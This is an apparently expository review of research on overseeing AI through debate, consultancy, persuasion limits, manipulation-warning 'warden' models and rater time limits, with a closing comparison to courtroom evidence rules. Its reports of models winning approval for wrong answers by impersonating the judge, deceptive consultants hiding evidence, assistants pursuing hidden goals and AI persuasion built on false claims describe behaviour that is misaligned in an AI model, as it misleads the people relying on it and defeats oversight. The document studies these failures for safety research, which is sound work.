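The researchers wanted to know how people could oversee an AI system with far more expertise than they have. They let only the debaters read the story to create that gap in expertise, not to protect the judge. The story represents everything such a system knows that its judge can't check. These experiments therefore measure what a judge loses by not seeing the source, and how much of that loss the debaters' arguments can make up. They don't test whether someone who could read the story would judge better without it.

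### Short debates beside an open story

Two earlier experiments came closer to testing whether the arguments are worth showing, because their judges could open the story. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022), 14 experienced writers each argued for assigned answers in at most 500 characters and picked up to three supporting quotations. They earned a bonus whenever a judge chose their answer, and a larger one if that answer was wrong. The 194 judges had 90 seconds per question, too little to read the story.

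Some judges saw only the story, some also saw the quotations for both answers, and some saw the quotations and the arguments. Quotations improved accuracy, but adding the arguments did not. On about half of the questions, the wrong answer had tempted both hurried and careful readers. Judges answered these questions correctly 68.0% of the time with the story alone, 73.3% with quotations, and 71.7% with quotations and arguments.

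Longer arguments and more quotations slightly swayed the judges. Every ten extra words in an argument made them 1.2 percentage points more likely to choose the answer it supported, although arguments for right answers weren't any longer than arguments for wrong ones. Each extra quotation added 4.2 points. In a survey of 91 of the judges, 21 said they had mistrusted the arguments and ignored them.

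The arguments in that experiment did not respond to each other, which may be why they didn't help. Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues therefore added a round of rebuttals in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022), and raised the limit to five minutes per judgment. Their 16 judges, the better-performing half of a larger group, could also decline to answer. With the story and quotations, the judges were right 74.8% of the time. Their accuracy was 72.8% when arguments were added and 72.2% when rebuttals were added too, but neither drop was statistically significant. When the researchers changed the scoring so that answering was worthwhile only if a judge was at least 75% sure, the arguments made no difference to the share of wrong answers.

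These null results may be more useful than the later successes for deciding what to show raters. They suggest that a judge with good quotations and some access to the source loses little or nothing without the arguments. The DeepMind raters also didn't benefit from seeing two AI outputs that argued for opposite verdicts.

### How much argument recovers

Michael and colleagues hid the story completely from judges and let them continue the debate for as long as they wanted. The 19 participants, 12 of them from New York University's debate team, took turns as debaters, consultants and judges. Each debater could write 750 characters a turn, of which 250 could be quotations. Consultants had twice as much space, so judges could see the same amount of text per round. Judges were right in 84% of debates and 74% of consultancies.

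These figures mean more when compared with what a judge could achieve by guessing and by reading. The share of the gap that a protocol recovers is

(accuracy − guessing) / (reading − guessing)

Guessing gives 50% accuracy. A careful reader would still fall short of 100%, because some of the questions are ambiguous or have the wrong official answer. Michael and colleagues estimated a ceiling of 92.5% from the debaters' opinions of the official answers. Debate closed 80% of the gap between guessing and that ceiling (34 of 42.5 percentage points), and consultancy closed about 56% (24 points).

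Even with 80% of the gap recovered, judges of debates made 16 mistakes per 100 questions, about twice the seven or eight expected with the full story. But the average debate revealed only 3.5% of the story.

Khan and colleagues replaced the human debaters with AI models and got similar results. They trained 30 people as judges and kept the 21 who agreed best with one another and gave the best explanations. They also had people answer with no help, and those people did somewhat better than guessing.

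| What the judge had | Human debaters (2023) | AI debaters (2024) |
|---|---|---|
| The question only | 50% (assumed) | 60% |
| Consultancy | 74% | 78% |
| Debate | 84% | 88% |
| The whole story | 92.5% (estimated) | At least 89% (expected) |

If the 92.5% ceiling also applied to the questions in the later experiment, debate would have closed 86% of the gap between the 60% baseline and that ceiling, and consultancy 55%. Letting judges question the debaters did not change the judges' accuracy. Judges could tell fairly well when they were likely to be right. Discarding every judgment made with less than 75% confidence left 65% of the questions, and judges answered 94% of those correctly.

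### Why one adviser is worse than two

Judges who questioned a consultant saw more of the story than those who watched a debate (5.8% on average, compared with 3.5%), but they made more mistakes. Their accuracy depended on who chose the quotations. Human consultants arguing for the wrong answer won 40% of the time, a false positive rate that would be disastrous in training. Michael and colleagues read the consultancies that judges got wrong and found that in 52% of them, the judge had failed to get the key evidence out of a dishonest consultant. In a debate, the opponent can quote the evidence that a dishonest debater hides.

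Consultancy also left judges overconfident. Their score in this experiment was the base-2 logarithm of the probability they gave to the right answer, minus 0.05 for each time they continued. Someone who says 50% at the start scores −1. Judges averaged −0.89 in debates and −1.24 in consultancies, so they would have scored better by skipping the consultancies and saying 50% every time. Judges can score this low while picking the right answer 74% of the time, as they did in consultancies, because confident mistakes lower the score so much. A judge who is always 95% sure loses 0.07 when right and 4.32 when wrong, which averages −1.18 with 74% accuracy and −0.75 with 84% accuracy.

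The mistakes in debates had different causes, some of which look easy to prevent. In 46% of them, the honest debater had failed to use important evidence from the story. In 38%, the judge had missed a clear argument from the honest side. A third of the mistakes came from ending the debate too soon, either after one round or right after the judge had switched sides, before anyone could answer the argument that had changed the judge's mind. Requiring one more round in those cases would take little extra effort.

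The 10-point advantage of debate over consultancy in this experiment was only just significant (p = 0.04). The researchers added consultancy several months after they began collecting debates, so the participants and their experience differed somewhat between the two conditions. Khan and colleagues' result matters partly because it repeats the finding with different judges and a more uniform procedure.

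### Better liars

Michael and colleagues also tested AI debaters, using OpenAI's GPT-4, and found no advantage for debate. Judges were right 78% of the time with two AI debaters and 80% with one AI consultant. The model was bad at defending wrong answers. Judges were right 87% of the time when it argued for the wrong answer, compared with 74% when it argued for the right one. A developer who tested only this model might have concluded that a second debater was unnecessary.

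Khan and colleagues made their models more persuasive, mainly by generating up to 32 versions of each argument and keeping the one that another model rated most likely to persuade the judge. With AI judges, this improved accuracy when two debaters argued opposite sides. It reduced accuracy when a single consultant argued, because the added persuasiveness helped consultants arguing for the wrong answer more than those arguing for the right one. These results may not hold for other models or stories.

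Debaters needed the quotation checker for this to work. In a further test with AI judges, Khan and colleagues compared debates with only quotations, only arguments, or both. Judges did worst with only arguments, since a debater on the wrong side could lie more easily. They did best with only quotations, because adding arguments helped the wrong side more than the right one. The researchers kept the arguments in their main experiments because they thought people would find them more natural to read, and they did not run this comparison with human judges.

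So a judge's accuracy seems to depend mostly on having a rival who chooses evidence and a checker that both sides must satisfy. Khan and colleagues acknowledge that without verified quotations, a debater could invent a story that makes the wrong answer right, and a judge who had never seen the original couldn't tell. For other kinds of work, developers would need an equivalent to the checker, such as a simulator for a mathematical claim or experimental data for a claim in physics. They would also need to handle knowledge that a model absorbed in training and can't cite.

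### When nothing is hidden

If debate works mainly by bringing out evidence, it should help less when the judge already has the evidence. Zachary Kenton and colleagues found roughly this in 2024, when they tested weak AI judges on mathematics, programming, logic and questions involving images. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) reports that debate's advantage over consultancy was smaller in those tests than in the experiments with a hidden story, and that in some settings it disappeared. Debate also didn't consistently beat letting the judge answer directly.

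Elasky and colleagues looked for when debate still helps. Their AI judges saw a programming problem or a logic puzzle, a stronger model's solution, and a critic's opinion of it. Unlike the debaters in the story experiments, the critic was free to agree. With three of the five model pairs they tested, adding the critic lowered the rate at which judges accepted wrong solutions by 7 to 10 percentage points and hardly changed how often they rejected right ones. With the other two pairs, it made no difference.

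In the three successful pairs, the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge treated its objections as claims to check. In the other two pairs, the critic was no better than the judge, and after hearing the critic, the judges checked the solution much less often and just summarised what the critic had said. Five pairs are too few to establish a rule, but judges in the experiments on AI assistants also stopped checking when someone else seemed to have done it.

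Later rounds of argument added nothing measurable in this setting, so a single independent critique was as good as a full debate and took less work. There is similar evidence from the hidden-story setting. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), an AI judge answered 82.5% of the easier questions correctly after a debate, 82.2% after two consultants argued for opposite answers, and 73.5% after a single consultant argued for one answer. On the harder questions, the figures were 65.7%, 62.0% and 56.7%. Most of the benefit came from hearing both sides, and relatively little from hearing them respond to each other.

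Debate may still help people who know little about a subject, even when no text is withheld from them. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, recruited 507 people for five experiments on little-known scientific and technological developments. About half held a mistaken general belief about their topic, such as that supersonic aircraft had never existed. Participants chose between two more specific claims, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Each side had three turns of at most 100 words, a limit meant to keep people's attention.

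Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after a debate, a statistically significant increase (p = 0.028). In a separate group that questioned a single AI consultant, it went from 51.3% to 48.8%. The debate result is encouraging because people corrected beliefs they already held, whereas judges of the hidden stories had no opinions to correct.

The result is less impressive as a measure of how well people can judge. The percentages suggest that about 92 people read these debates and 80 questioned a consultant. With groups of that size, 57.6% isn't clearly better than chance, and the difference in final accuracy between the two groups could easily be random. The debate group also started below 50%, so it had more room to improve. A vote across several people's answers, weighted by their confidence, was 65.3% accurate, the best result in the experiments. Letting people discuss the debate afterwards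 didn't help. The experiment didn't compare the 100-word turns with longer ones, so it doesn't show whether the limit protected judges or deprived them of useful detail.

### Rhetoric in a debate

*AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct test of whether a debater can win by style alone. In the study, AI models debated who was guilty in four detective stories. One side accused the culprit, and the other accused the innocent person whom readers of the story most often suspected. Each of 369 people read one debate, but not the story, and decided which side was right.

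The debaters had to keep to facts from the story. In most debates, the researchers then had the AI rewrite one side's arguments and rebuttals using one of four tricks:

- Anchoring, which means repeatedly tying the case to facts stated at the beginning.
- Verbosity, with more words and an additional supporting reason.
- Fallacies, such as pretending that only two explanations are possible.
- Jargon, in the form of legal or technical language that adds no information.

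Some rewritten debates helped the true side and others helped the false side, so the researchers could separate the effect of the trick from the strength of the case.

| Who used a trick | Number of judges | Judges who chose the first speaker |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 72 | 70.8% |
| The first speaker | 148 | 66.9% |
| The second speaker | 149 | 49.7% |

Liu and colleagues report that the tricks moved verdicts by 8.6 percentage points towards the side using them (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2), which is half the difference between the last two rows. None of the four tricks had a statistically significant effect by itself. Their estimated effects ranged from 7.1 points for fallacies to 11.1 for verbosity, but the experiment was too small to show whether the effects differed.

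Using a trick gained the second speaker 21 points compared with debates in which nobody used one, but it gained the first speaker nothing. Only 72 people read the debates without tricks, so this pattern may not hold up, but it suggests an important difference between the speakers that isn't visible in the average of 8.6.

The 8.6 points would overstate the effect of ordinary rhetoric, because the researchers kept a rewritten debate only if it changed the verdict of at least one of six AI judges in the intended direction and moved none of them the other way. That selection is reasonable for studying an adversary. The opponent's words also stayed the same when the other side adopted a trick, whereas in a real debate the opponent could point out that an argument was circular or that the jargon meant nothing. The experiment shows that style can sway a judge when nobody objects to it, but it didn't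 test how much an objection would help.

### Speaking first

Speaking order seemed to matter more than any trick. Judges were right 63% of the time when the side accusing the culprit spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. In the debates without tricks, the difference was larger (75% and 32%). If order caused the difference, a developer could at least cancel it out by showing each order to half of the judges, as Carro and colleagues did by swapping the arguments.

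However, each story had only one speaking order. The culprit's accuser spoke first in two stories and second in the other two, so comparing the two orders also means comparing different stories. Among the judges who explained their verdicts, accuracy was 72% and 66% on the first pair of stories and 29% and 51% on the second. Either a first-speaker advantage or a harder second pair would produce these figures. Researchers would have to run the same stories in both orders to tell which is responsible.

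Overall, judges were right about 52% of the time, far below the 84% and 88% in the hidden-story experiments, and they did no better in the debates without tricks. Liu and colleagues' judges were online recruits who judged a single debate after one practice round. The false suspect was the one that looked most guilty, and there were no marked, checked quotations to distinguish from the debaters' own account of the facts. We can't tell from the experiment which of these differences mattered most, but it does show that two opposing sides and a ban on invention aren't enough to make a judge reliable.

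### Who resisted

After giving their verdicts, judges said which side had seemed more biased in its style or reasoning. The 88 who correctly identified the side using a trick had chosen that side 48% of the time, compared with 63% for everyone else. Noticing a trick may help people resist it. But because the question came after the verdict, people may also have been more inclined to call a side biased if they had rejected it. Nearly half of those who read a debate without tricks also said they had noticed bias.

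Those 88 judges were about as accurate as the rest (52% versus 51%). That makes sense, because the true side used tricks as often as the false side. A judge who marks down an argument for its style will reject some true answers as well as false ones. Spotting manipulation would improve accuracy only if the false side manipulated more than the true side, and a system trained to win would have reason to use whatever works, whichever side it argues.

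People who had judged or taken part in debates were no more accurate than others and no less likely to follow the side using a trick. Familiarity with the particular trick made no difference either. Judges who knew detective stories well were right 42% of the time, compared with 58% for those who didn't, although with so many comparisons this difference could be chance. The most confident judges were right less than half the time, whereas confident verdicts in Khan and colleagues' experiment were usually correct.

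The kind of evidence judges paid attention to may have mattered more. Judges whose explanations relied on physical evidence were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for the others. In the story of a stolen necklace, 85% of those who cited physical evidence, such as marks in the carpet, found the culprit, compared with 25% of the others, many of whom chose a colonel whose baggy suit had large pockets. But physical evidence didn't help in every story, and judges who relied on it still followed the side using a trick 69% of the time. Directing judges towards such evidence would be worth testing, though it could backfire if a debater learned what they had been told to look for.

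### Training against an AI judge

Debate was designed as a training method, and Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) tested it as one in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, using AI judges instead of people. They trained a Gemini model to solve mathematics problems for the approval of a weaker model, which saw the whole visible solution. Without an opponent, the model in training soon learned to win approval for wrong answers, for example by inserting remarks that impersonated the judge, and its accuracy fell. When it also had to play a critic, rewarded for persuading the judge that solutions were wrong, its accuracy peaked at 74.7% instead of 72.6% and stayed near the peak. Training on the true answers reached 77.3%. Without a word limit, the critic wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every time because the judge favoured length. Limits of up to 150 words stopped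 this but sometimes kept the critic from fully explaining a subtle error. In related work by Wells and colleagues, critics learned to exploit the judge with spurious objections. These results show that an opponent can reduce reward hacking during training, and that limiting what the opponent may say can be necessary even when the judge sees the whole visible solution. They don't show that people would be equally hard to exploit, or that 150 words is the right limit for them. The AI judge never learned from its mistakes, as a person might, and mathematical solutions can be checked line by line, whereas a judge who can't read the story being debated has to rely on what the debaters choose to quote.

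## Do shorter messages and less time protect people from persuasion?

Kenton and colleagues' 150-word limit stopped a critic from winning over an AI judge with ever longer critiques. The best evidence on whether such limits protect people comes from experiments on political persuasion, in which an AI model tries to change someone's view of a policy. Most of these policy questions have no right answer, and the researchers gave participants no document to check the claims against. The experiments therefore measure how much messages change people's views, and they don't directly show how often a limit would save a rater from a mistake.

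### Conversations and single messages

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 19 models argue with 76,977 UK adults about 707 political issues. Each person rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. The researchers compared these ratings with those of a control group that nobody had tried to persuade.

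Some participants read a single 200-word message instead of having a conversation. A conversation with OpenAI's GPT-4o moved people 2.9 points further than its message did, and a conversation with GPT-4.5 moved them 3.6 points further. Conversation was therefore 41% to 52% more persuasive, but the message alone still had about two-thirds of the effect. The conversations averaged seven turns and presumably contained more text than the message, so we can't tell how much of the difference came from the interaction rather than the extra text.

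Much of the persuasion seems to come from factual claims. Models told to supply facts and evidence moved people by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for models told only to be as persuasive as possible. Models told to appeal to people's moral values were less persuasive than those told only to persuade. Across the eight strategies in the experiment, each additional checkable claim was associated with another 0.30 points of persuasion.

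More persuasive models also tended to be less accurate. One version of GPT-4o made accurate claims 62% of the time when told to use information, compared with 78% under other instructions. In another test, a reward model trained to predict how much each reply would change a person's belief picked the best of at least 12 candidate replies. This is similar to RLHF, but with belief change as the target instead of approval. Among open models, it added 2.3 points of persuasion and lowered the share of accurate claims by 2.2 percentage points. The false claims may be a by-product of making so many claims, because telling one model to invent information didn't make it significantly more persuasive.

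Personal information about the participants made little difference. Models that had it were 0.43 points more persuasive on average, and no method of personalisation added more than one point.

| What makes the AI persuasive | Effect | What a length limit would do |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation instead of one message | 2.9 to 3.6 points | Remove it only if the AI gets a single message |
| Each extra factual claim | About 0.30 points | Remove the claims that no longer fit |
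| False claims | No clear effect beyond adding to the number of claims | Reduce their number, but not necessarily their share |
| Personalisation | 0.43 points | Very little, since a short message can be personal too |

### Slowing the advocate down

In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) later compared newer models with human persuaders, including champion debaters. Without restrictions, the AI wrote 294 words per reply, answered in under a second and moved attitudes by about 14 points. When the researchers held it to roughly the debaters' pace, with 55 words per reply and a 92-second wait, its effect fell by 4.2 points (95% confidence interval 2.8 to 5.5). It was then about as persuasive as debaters who had trained against the AI.

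Cutting the replies by four-fifths removed only about 30% of the persuasive effect. Checkable claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12, but the trained debaters did equally well with about five, so even a much tighter limit on claims might leave most of the effect in place.

The experiment changed length and speed together, so either could explain the drop. Over six or so replies, the waits gave people nearly ten minutes in total to think about what they had read. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that the unrestricted AI's long, rapid messages may have left people less opportunity to evaluate its claims and think of objections. If so, the extra time provided part of the protection.

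People were bad at noticing falsehoods. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate barely correlated (0.05) with people's sense that their partner had lied or made things up. Inaccurate claims were also about as strongly associated with persuasion as accurate ones. A shorter argument contains fewer false claims, but these results give no reason to think people would recognise the ones that remain.

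Among people who answered again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had faded from 12.9 points to 1.9. That is somewhat reassuring for politics, but it doesn't help with rating, because a rater records a verdict immediately and the developer trains on it.

Limiting claims may protect people even less when the aim is to get them to act. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026), a conversation with an AI raised the share of people who signed a real petition by 19.7 percentage points in the second of two experiments. Supplying information about the issue was among the best ways to change attitudes but the least effective of eight ways to get signatures, although it still raised signing by 16.2 points. Approving a code change or granting an agent access to files is also an action, so emotional appeals or requests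 for small commitments might win approval even with few facts. The comparison isn't exact, because the effect on signing was concentrated among people who already supported the cause.

### Corrections need room too

A length limit also restricts an AI that is right. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) asked people to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and their evidence for it. GPT-4 Turbo then argued against that evidence for three rounds, which took 8.4 minutes on average. In the first experiment, belief fell by 16.8 points more than in a control group, and 27% of people who had the conversation ended up below the midpoint of the scale, compared with 2% of the control group. In the second, belief fell by 12.3 points more than in the control group. The effect hadn't measurably faded two months later.

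Costello and colleagues argue that earlier corrections failed because they were too shallow and general to answer each believer's particular evidence. If they are right, one short standard message would lose much of the benefit, but they didn't test a shorter conversation, so we don't know how much. Hiding the AI's identity, another common restriction, probably wouldn't change the effect much. In *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025) found that such conversations work even when people think the AI is human.

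The same method can also strengthen false beliefs. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026), people discussed a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with ordinary GPT-4o. The model raised belief by 11.9 points when told to argue for the theory and lowered it by 12.9 when told to argue against it. The sizes of these two effects did not differ significantly, though arguing against the theory produced more very large changes of mind.

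Telling the model to use accurate arguments was more selective than a length limit is likely to be. The instruction cut the rise in false belief to 4.6 points, while arguments against the theories still lowered belief by 11.0. If a length limit instead removed 30% of the effect in both directions, as in the experiment on the debaters' pace, it would leave a rise of 8.3 points and a fall of 9.0, so false arguments would remain nearly as persuasive as true ones.

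A developer can't rely on an instruction to use accurate facts if the model is an adversary, and even obedient models got around it. A model told to argue for a conspiracy with accurate facts didn't do so about 15% of the time, and often argued against the conspiracy instead. When it complied, it was still 64% as persuasive as usual, partly because it selected true facts and left out context.

Correcting people afterwards worked better. In the first experiment, belief fell to 5.8 points below its starting level after a second conversation revealed the deception and rebutted the false claims. This suggests letting someone answer the argument before raters give a verdict.

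### Adding an adviser

In *LLM Wardens*, Wachowiak, Blain and colleagues (2026) tested a way to protect people from persuasion during a conversation with an AI. A second AI, the warden, reads the exchange and can privately advise the person after each message. It can't block anything or see the first AI's private reasoning.

In the experiment, 120 people made four decisions: which candidate to hire, which fund to invest in, which business strategy to present and how much file access to give a coding agent. In two of the four, the AI helping them had a hidden goal, such as selling a fund with high fees. This AI got the decision it wanted 65.4% of the time without a warden and 30.4% of the time with one. The reduction was 38 to 45 percentage points in three of the decisions, but only 19 points in hiring, where it was not significant. Giving the manipulative AI a profile of the person's personality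 and knowledge had no clear effect.

The warden also made people too suspicious of honest help. It sometimes treated an ordinary discussion of two candidates' strengths and weaknesses as manipulation, and honest assistants succeeded 8.6 percentage points less often when it was present. The warden prevents 35 bad decisions per 100 conversations with manipulative assistants, and about nine good decisions per 100 with honest ones. If both mistakes are equally harmful, it does more good than harm only when at least one conversation in five is manipulative. The true threshold may be lower, because people who refused an honest coding agent access to a folder usually offered something narrower, such as the specific files it needed.

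Other warnings can have the same drawback. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* reports an experiment in which ChatGPT argued for the consensus view among economists. People who saw the chatbot as politically biased were less persuaded, even though it had instructions not to deceive them.

Wardens don't have to be as capable as the AI they watch. In simulations with AI models in place of people, manipulation succeeded 34.7% of the time without a warden, 13.5% with a weak one and 10.8% with one as strong as the manipulator. This makes the approach attractive for overseeing systems more capable than any trusted adviser. But Wachowiak and colleagues didn't train a manipulator to get past the warden. They also didn't compare the warden with a shorter conversation, so their results show that adding the right text can protect people, but not whether it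 protects them better than removing text would.

### A sixteenth of a second

An experiment on images suggests that even a very short look at something can be long enough for an attack. *Adversarial examples* are inputs that someone has altered to make an AI model give a wrong answer, such as a picture of a cat with small changes that make the model label it a dog. People looking at the altered picture normally just see a cat with some odd texture.

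In *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (2018), Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues altered images to fool ten vision models at once, after adding a filter to the models that imitated the human eye. They showed the images to 38 people for 63 or 71 milliseconds, followed by random patterns to interrupt further processing. People then chose between two labels, such as cat and dog.

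The alterations made people choose the wrong label more often. To check whether they were simply spoiling the picture, the researchers also added the same pattern upside down, which caused fewer mistakes. In another test, they showed pictures that fitted neither label, such as an aeroplane altered to make the models classify it as a dog. People chose the label the attack targeted more often than chance. This bias was significant in their quicker responses but not in their slowest ones.

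With no time limit, people generally still saw the original animal. One explanation is that the brain's first impression resembles what these models compute, and slower processing corrects it. Elsayed and colleagues note that people with unlimited time may instead be just as vulnerable, but to different attacks.

Longer viewing doesn't remove the influence completely. In *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023), people could look for as long as they liked. With pictures of cats and dogs, they made mistakes on 13.5% of altered images, compared with 8.9% when the alteration was upside down, though some of that difference may have come from the changes hiding useful parts of the picture. In three other experiments, each with about 390 people, participants saw two nearly identical versions of one image and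 chose which looked more like, say, a cat. They picked the same version as the models about 3 to 7 percentage points more often than chance. The bias was real but tiny, and people had little else to base their choice on.

Researchers disagree about how similarly people and models respond to adversarial images. *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* found that people agreed only weakly with the models on a range of these images, and that agreement fell to near chance once the researchers controlled for the choice of images and the answers people could choose from.

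Three minutes is nearly 3,000 times as long as these flashes, and reading an argument is very different from recognising a cat. The experiments are useful mainly because they distinguish limiting how long people look from limiting how much information they receive. A photograph shown for a sixteenth of a second still contains far more information than a low-bandwidth overseer would be allowed to read. Showing it more briefly leaves the attack in the image and gives the viewer less chance to correct a first impression.

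### Advice under time pressure

People also make a first impression of an AI's answer, and may not move far enough away from it. Psychologists call this anchoring. Rastogi, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Deciding Fast and Slow*, describe it with a formula for how a person combines three things when judging whether an answer is right:

odds = E^α × A^β × P^γ

E is how much more likely the evidence would be if the answer were right than if it were wrong. A is the same ratio for the AI's verdict, and P is the odds that the answer is right before seeing either. A perfect reasoner sets all three exponents to 1. Anchoring means giving the AI's verdict too much weight, with β greater than 1.

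Suppose the starting odds that an answer is right are even, the evidence is three times as likely if it is wrong (E = 1/3), and the AI's approval is twice as likely if it is right (A = 2). A perfect reasoner gets odds of 2/3 and rejects the answer. A person with β = 2 sees the same evidence but accepts the answer, because the approval multiplies their odds by 4 instead of 2, giving 4/3.

In one experiment, online workers made decisions after seeing an AI's prediction. With more time, they moved further from the prediction when they needed to. A second experiment divided a limited amount of time so that people got more of it when the AI was less confident. Overall performance was about the same as under other ways of dividing the time. But when people could also see how confident the AI was, they more often rejected wrong predictions made with low confidence. This wouldn't help against a model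 that has learned to sound confident when it is wrong, because raters would have the least time for its most dangerous answers.

Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues (2023) tested the effect of time pressure in *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*. Participants solved logic puzzles about which medicine to give a sick alien. Some saw an AI's recommendation and explanation before deciding, while others saw them only after making a first decision alone. In the main comparison, with 316 people, time pressure made participants who saw the advice first decide faster and made them more likely to follow wrong advice.

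An earlier experiment with 159 people switched the timer on and off between five-minute blocks. Once people had worked under time pressure, their behaviour stayed much the same in blocks without the timer. If raters respond the same way, a developer who rushes them on routine cases can't assume they will slow down on important ones.

Asking people to decide before showing them the advice is a promising alternative. Buçinca and colleagues found in 2021 that it reduced over-reliance. People still see the advice eventually, but they think about the evidence before the advice can anchor them. However, Swaroop and colleagues point to other research suggesting that experts may pay less attention to good advice after working hard on their own answer. They also cite experiments by Cao and colleagues in which time pressure increased or decreased reliance on advice shown second, depending on the task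 and on when the pressure began.

More time isn't enough by itself. In a study of clinical records by Levy and colleagues, people spent longer on cases where the AI's recommendation was wrong but were still less accurate on them. The freelancers in the study by Recchia and colleagues had plenty of time for research but still grew more confident in wrong answers.

### Reading time and checking time

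None of these experiments shows that a time limit makes people's judgments more accurate. The closest is the one that slowed down the AI, but it limited the AI advocate and gave the person more time to think.

A single timer for a whole task, like the one in the experiment by Wen and colleagues, covers both reading the AI's case and checking it, so the rater has to decide which to cut. Reading a confident explanation is quicker than searching a long document, and the people solving puzzles relied more on advice when they were in a hurry. A tight limit could therefore lead raters to rely more on the AI's case and less on the source material.

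A fair test would vary argument length and checking time separately. Raters could read either a 200-word or a 1,000-word argument, then have either three or ten minutes with the source. The answers should include wrong ones from a model trained to win approval, so that researchers can count how many wrong answers raters accept. If raters accepted fewer after reading the shorter argument, even with the same time to check, the benefit would come from less exposure to the advocate. If they didn't, shorter arguments would probably help mainly by saving time, and only if raters could spend that time on the source.

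## What do courts gain and lose by keeping evidence from those who judge?

Jurors, like the judges in the debate experiments, choose between two sides without looking anything up. US courts also keep some relevant evidence from them, partly on the theory that jurors decide better without it. Lawyers have argued about that theory for two centuries, and psychologists have tested parts of it in mock trials.

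### What jurors don't hear

The most general rule is Rule 403 of the Federal Rules of Evidence. It lets a judge exclude relevant evidence if the danger of unfair prejudice, confusion or wasted time substantially outweighs its probative value, which is how much it helps to prove something that matters in the case. Evidence is unfairly prejudicial if it leads jurors to decide for a bad reason, as when gruesome photographs make them want to punish somebody. Hurting one side's case isn't enough, since all good evidence does that. Because the danger must substantially outweigh the probative value, jurors still see the evidence when the two are evenly balanced.

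Other rules exclude whole categories of evidence, with many exceptions. A prosecutor generally can't argue that a man stole a car because he is the kind of person who steals. Courts usually exclude hearsay, a statement made outside court and offered to prove that its content is true, because the other side can't cross-examine the person who made it. Under Rule 702, experts may give opinions only if they have enough facts and have applied reliable methods to them.

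*Can Judges Ignore Inadmissible Information?* (Wistrich, Guthrie and Rachlinski, 2005) distinguishes evidence rules meant to make verdicts more accurate from those that serve another purpose, even if they make verdicts less accurate.

| What the rules keep out | Main purpose |
|---|---|
| Evidence likely to mislead or inflame jurors | Accuracy |
| Most convictions more than ten years old | Accuracy |
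| Expert opinions based on unreliable methods | Accuracy |
| Private legal advice between lawyer and client | Letting clients speak openly to their lawyers |
| Offers made in settlement talks | Encouraging people to settle |
| Confessions obtained after a suspect has asked for a lawyer | Protecting suspects' rights |

Some rules have more than one purpose. Laws that exclude an alleged rape victim's sexual history from evidence protect privacy and make it easier for victims to come forward, but lawmakers also doubted that the history was good evidence.

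Courts exclude some evidence to make verdicts more accurate and some for other reasons. A client's admission to a lawyer, for example, might be the best evidence in the case, and courts exclude it knowing that they may reach the wrong verdict. Only the rules meant to improve accuracy rest on the claim that people judge better when they see less, so the distinction matters for anyone who cites courts as a precedent for restricting what raters see.

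Keeping evidence from a jury also requires someone to look at it first. Under Rule 104(a), the trial judge does this and may consider almost anything except privileged material (Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules, 2026). This works well in a jury trial because the judge doesn't give the verdict. But Wistrich and colleagues note that about a third of civil trials have no jury, so the judge who excludes the evidence must then disregard it when deciding the case. An AI developer who wants to hide misleading explanations from raters has a similar problem, since someone has to read the explanations to pick out the misleading ones.

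### Telling jurors to disregard it

When jurors hear something they shouldn't have, such as a witness blurting out that the defendant has been in prison, the judge may tell them to disregard it. In other cases the judge lets them use the evidence for one purpose only. Stetson University's *Pay No Attention to the Man Behind the Curtain* (2025) describes a recorded interrogation in which a detective told the suspect that the police were confident they had the right person. The jury was supposed to use those words to understand the suspect's replies, but not as evidence of guilt.

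Courts presume that jurors follow such instructions, but Justice Robert Jackson of the Supreme Court wrote in 1949 that all practising lawyers knew this to be "unmitigated fiction". The Court made an exception in Bruton v. United States (1968), holding that an instruction could not adequately protect a defendant after the jury had heard a confession that incriminated him from a co-defendant who did not testify.

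Steblay, Hosch and colleagues (2006), in *The Impact on Juror Verdicts of Judicial Instruction to Disregard Inadmissible Evidence*, combined 48 studies with 8,474 participants. Inadmissible evidence moved verdicts in the direction it pointed, and telling jurors to ignore it still left a small but consistent effect. Jurors were more likely to comply when the judge gave a reason. Evidence made a particularly strong impression when one side contested it and the judge allowed it, so objecting could backfire.

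Whether jurors disregard excluded evidence seems to depend on why it was excluded. Wistrich and colleagues describe a 1997 experiment by Saul Kassin and Samuel Sommers in which mock jurors learned of a wiretapped phone call that pointed to the defendant's guilt. When the judge excluded the recording because the police had no warrant, 55% of jurors still voted to convict, compared with 24% when the judge excluded it because it was inaudible. Wistrich and colleagues conclude that a good enough reason lets people decide almost as if they had never encountered the evidence. The jurors were apparently willing to give up evidence they thought was unreliable, but less willing to give up good evidence because of how the police had got it.

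This is discouraging for a developer who wants to show raters an AI system's explanation and tell them not to rely on it. The most effective reason to give them would be that the explanation is untrustworthy. But if the system is right nine times out of ten, raters will soon notice that its explanations usually lead to the right answer.

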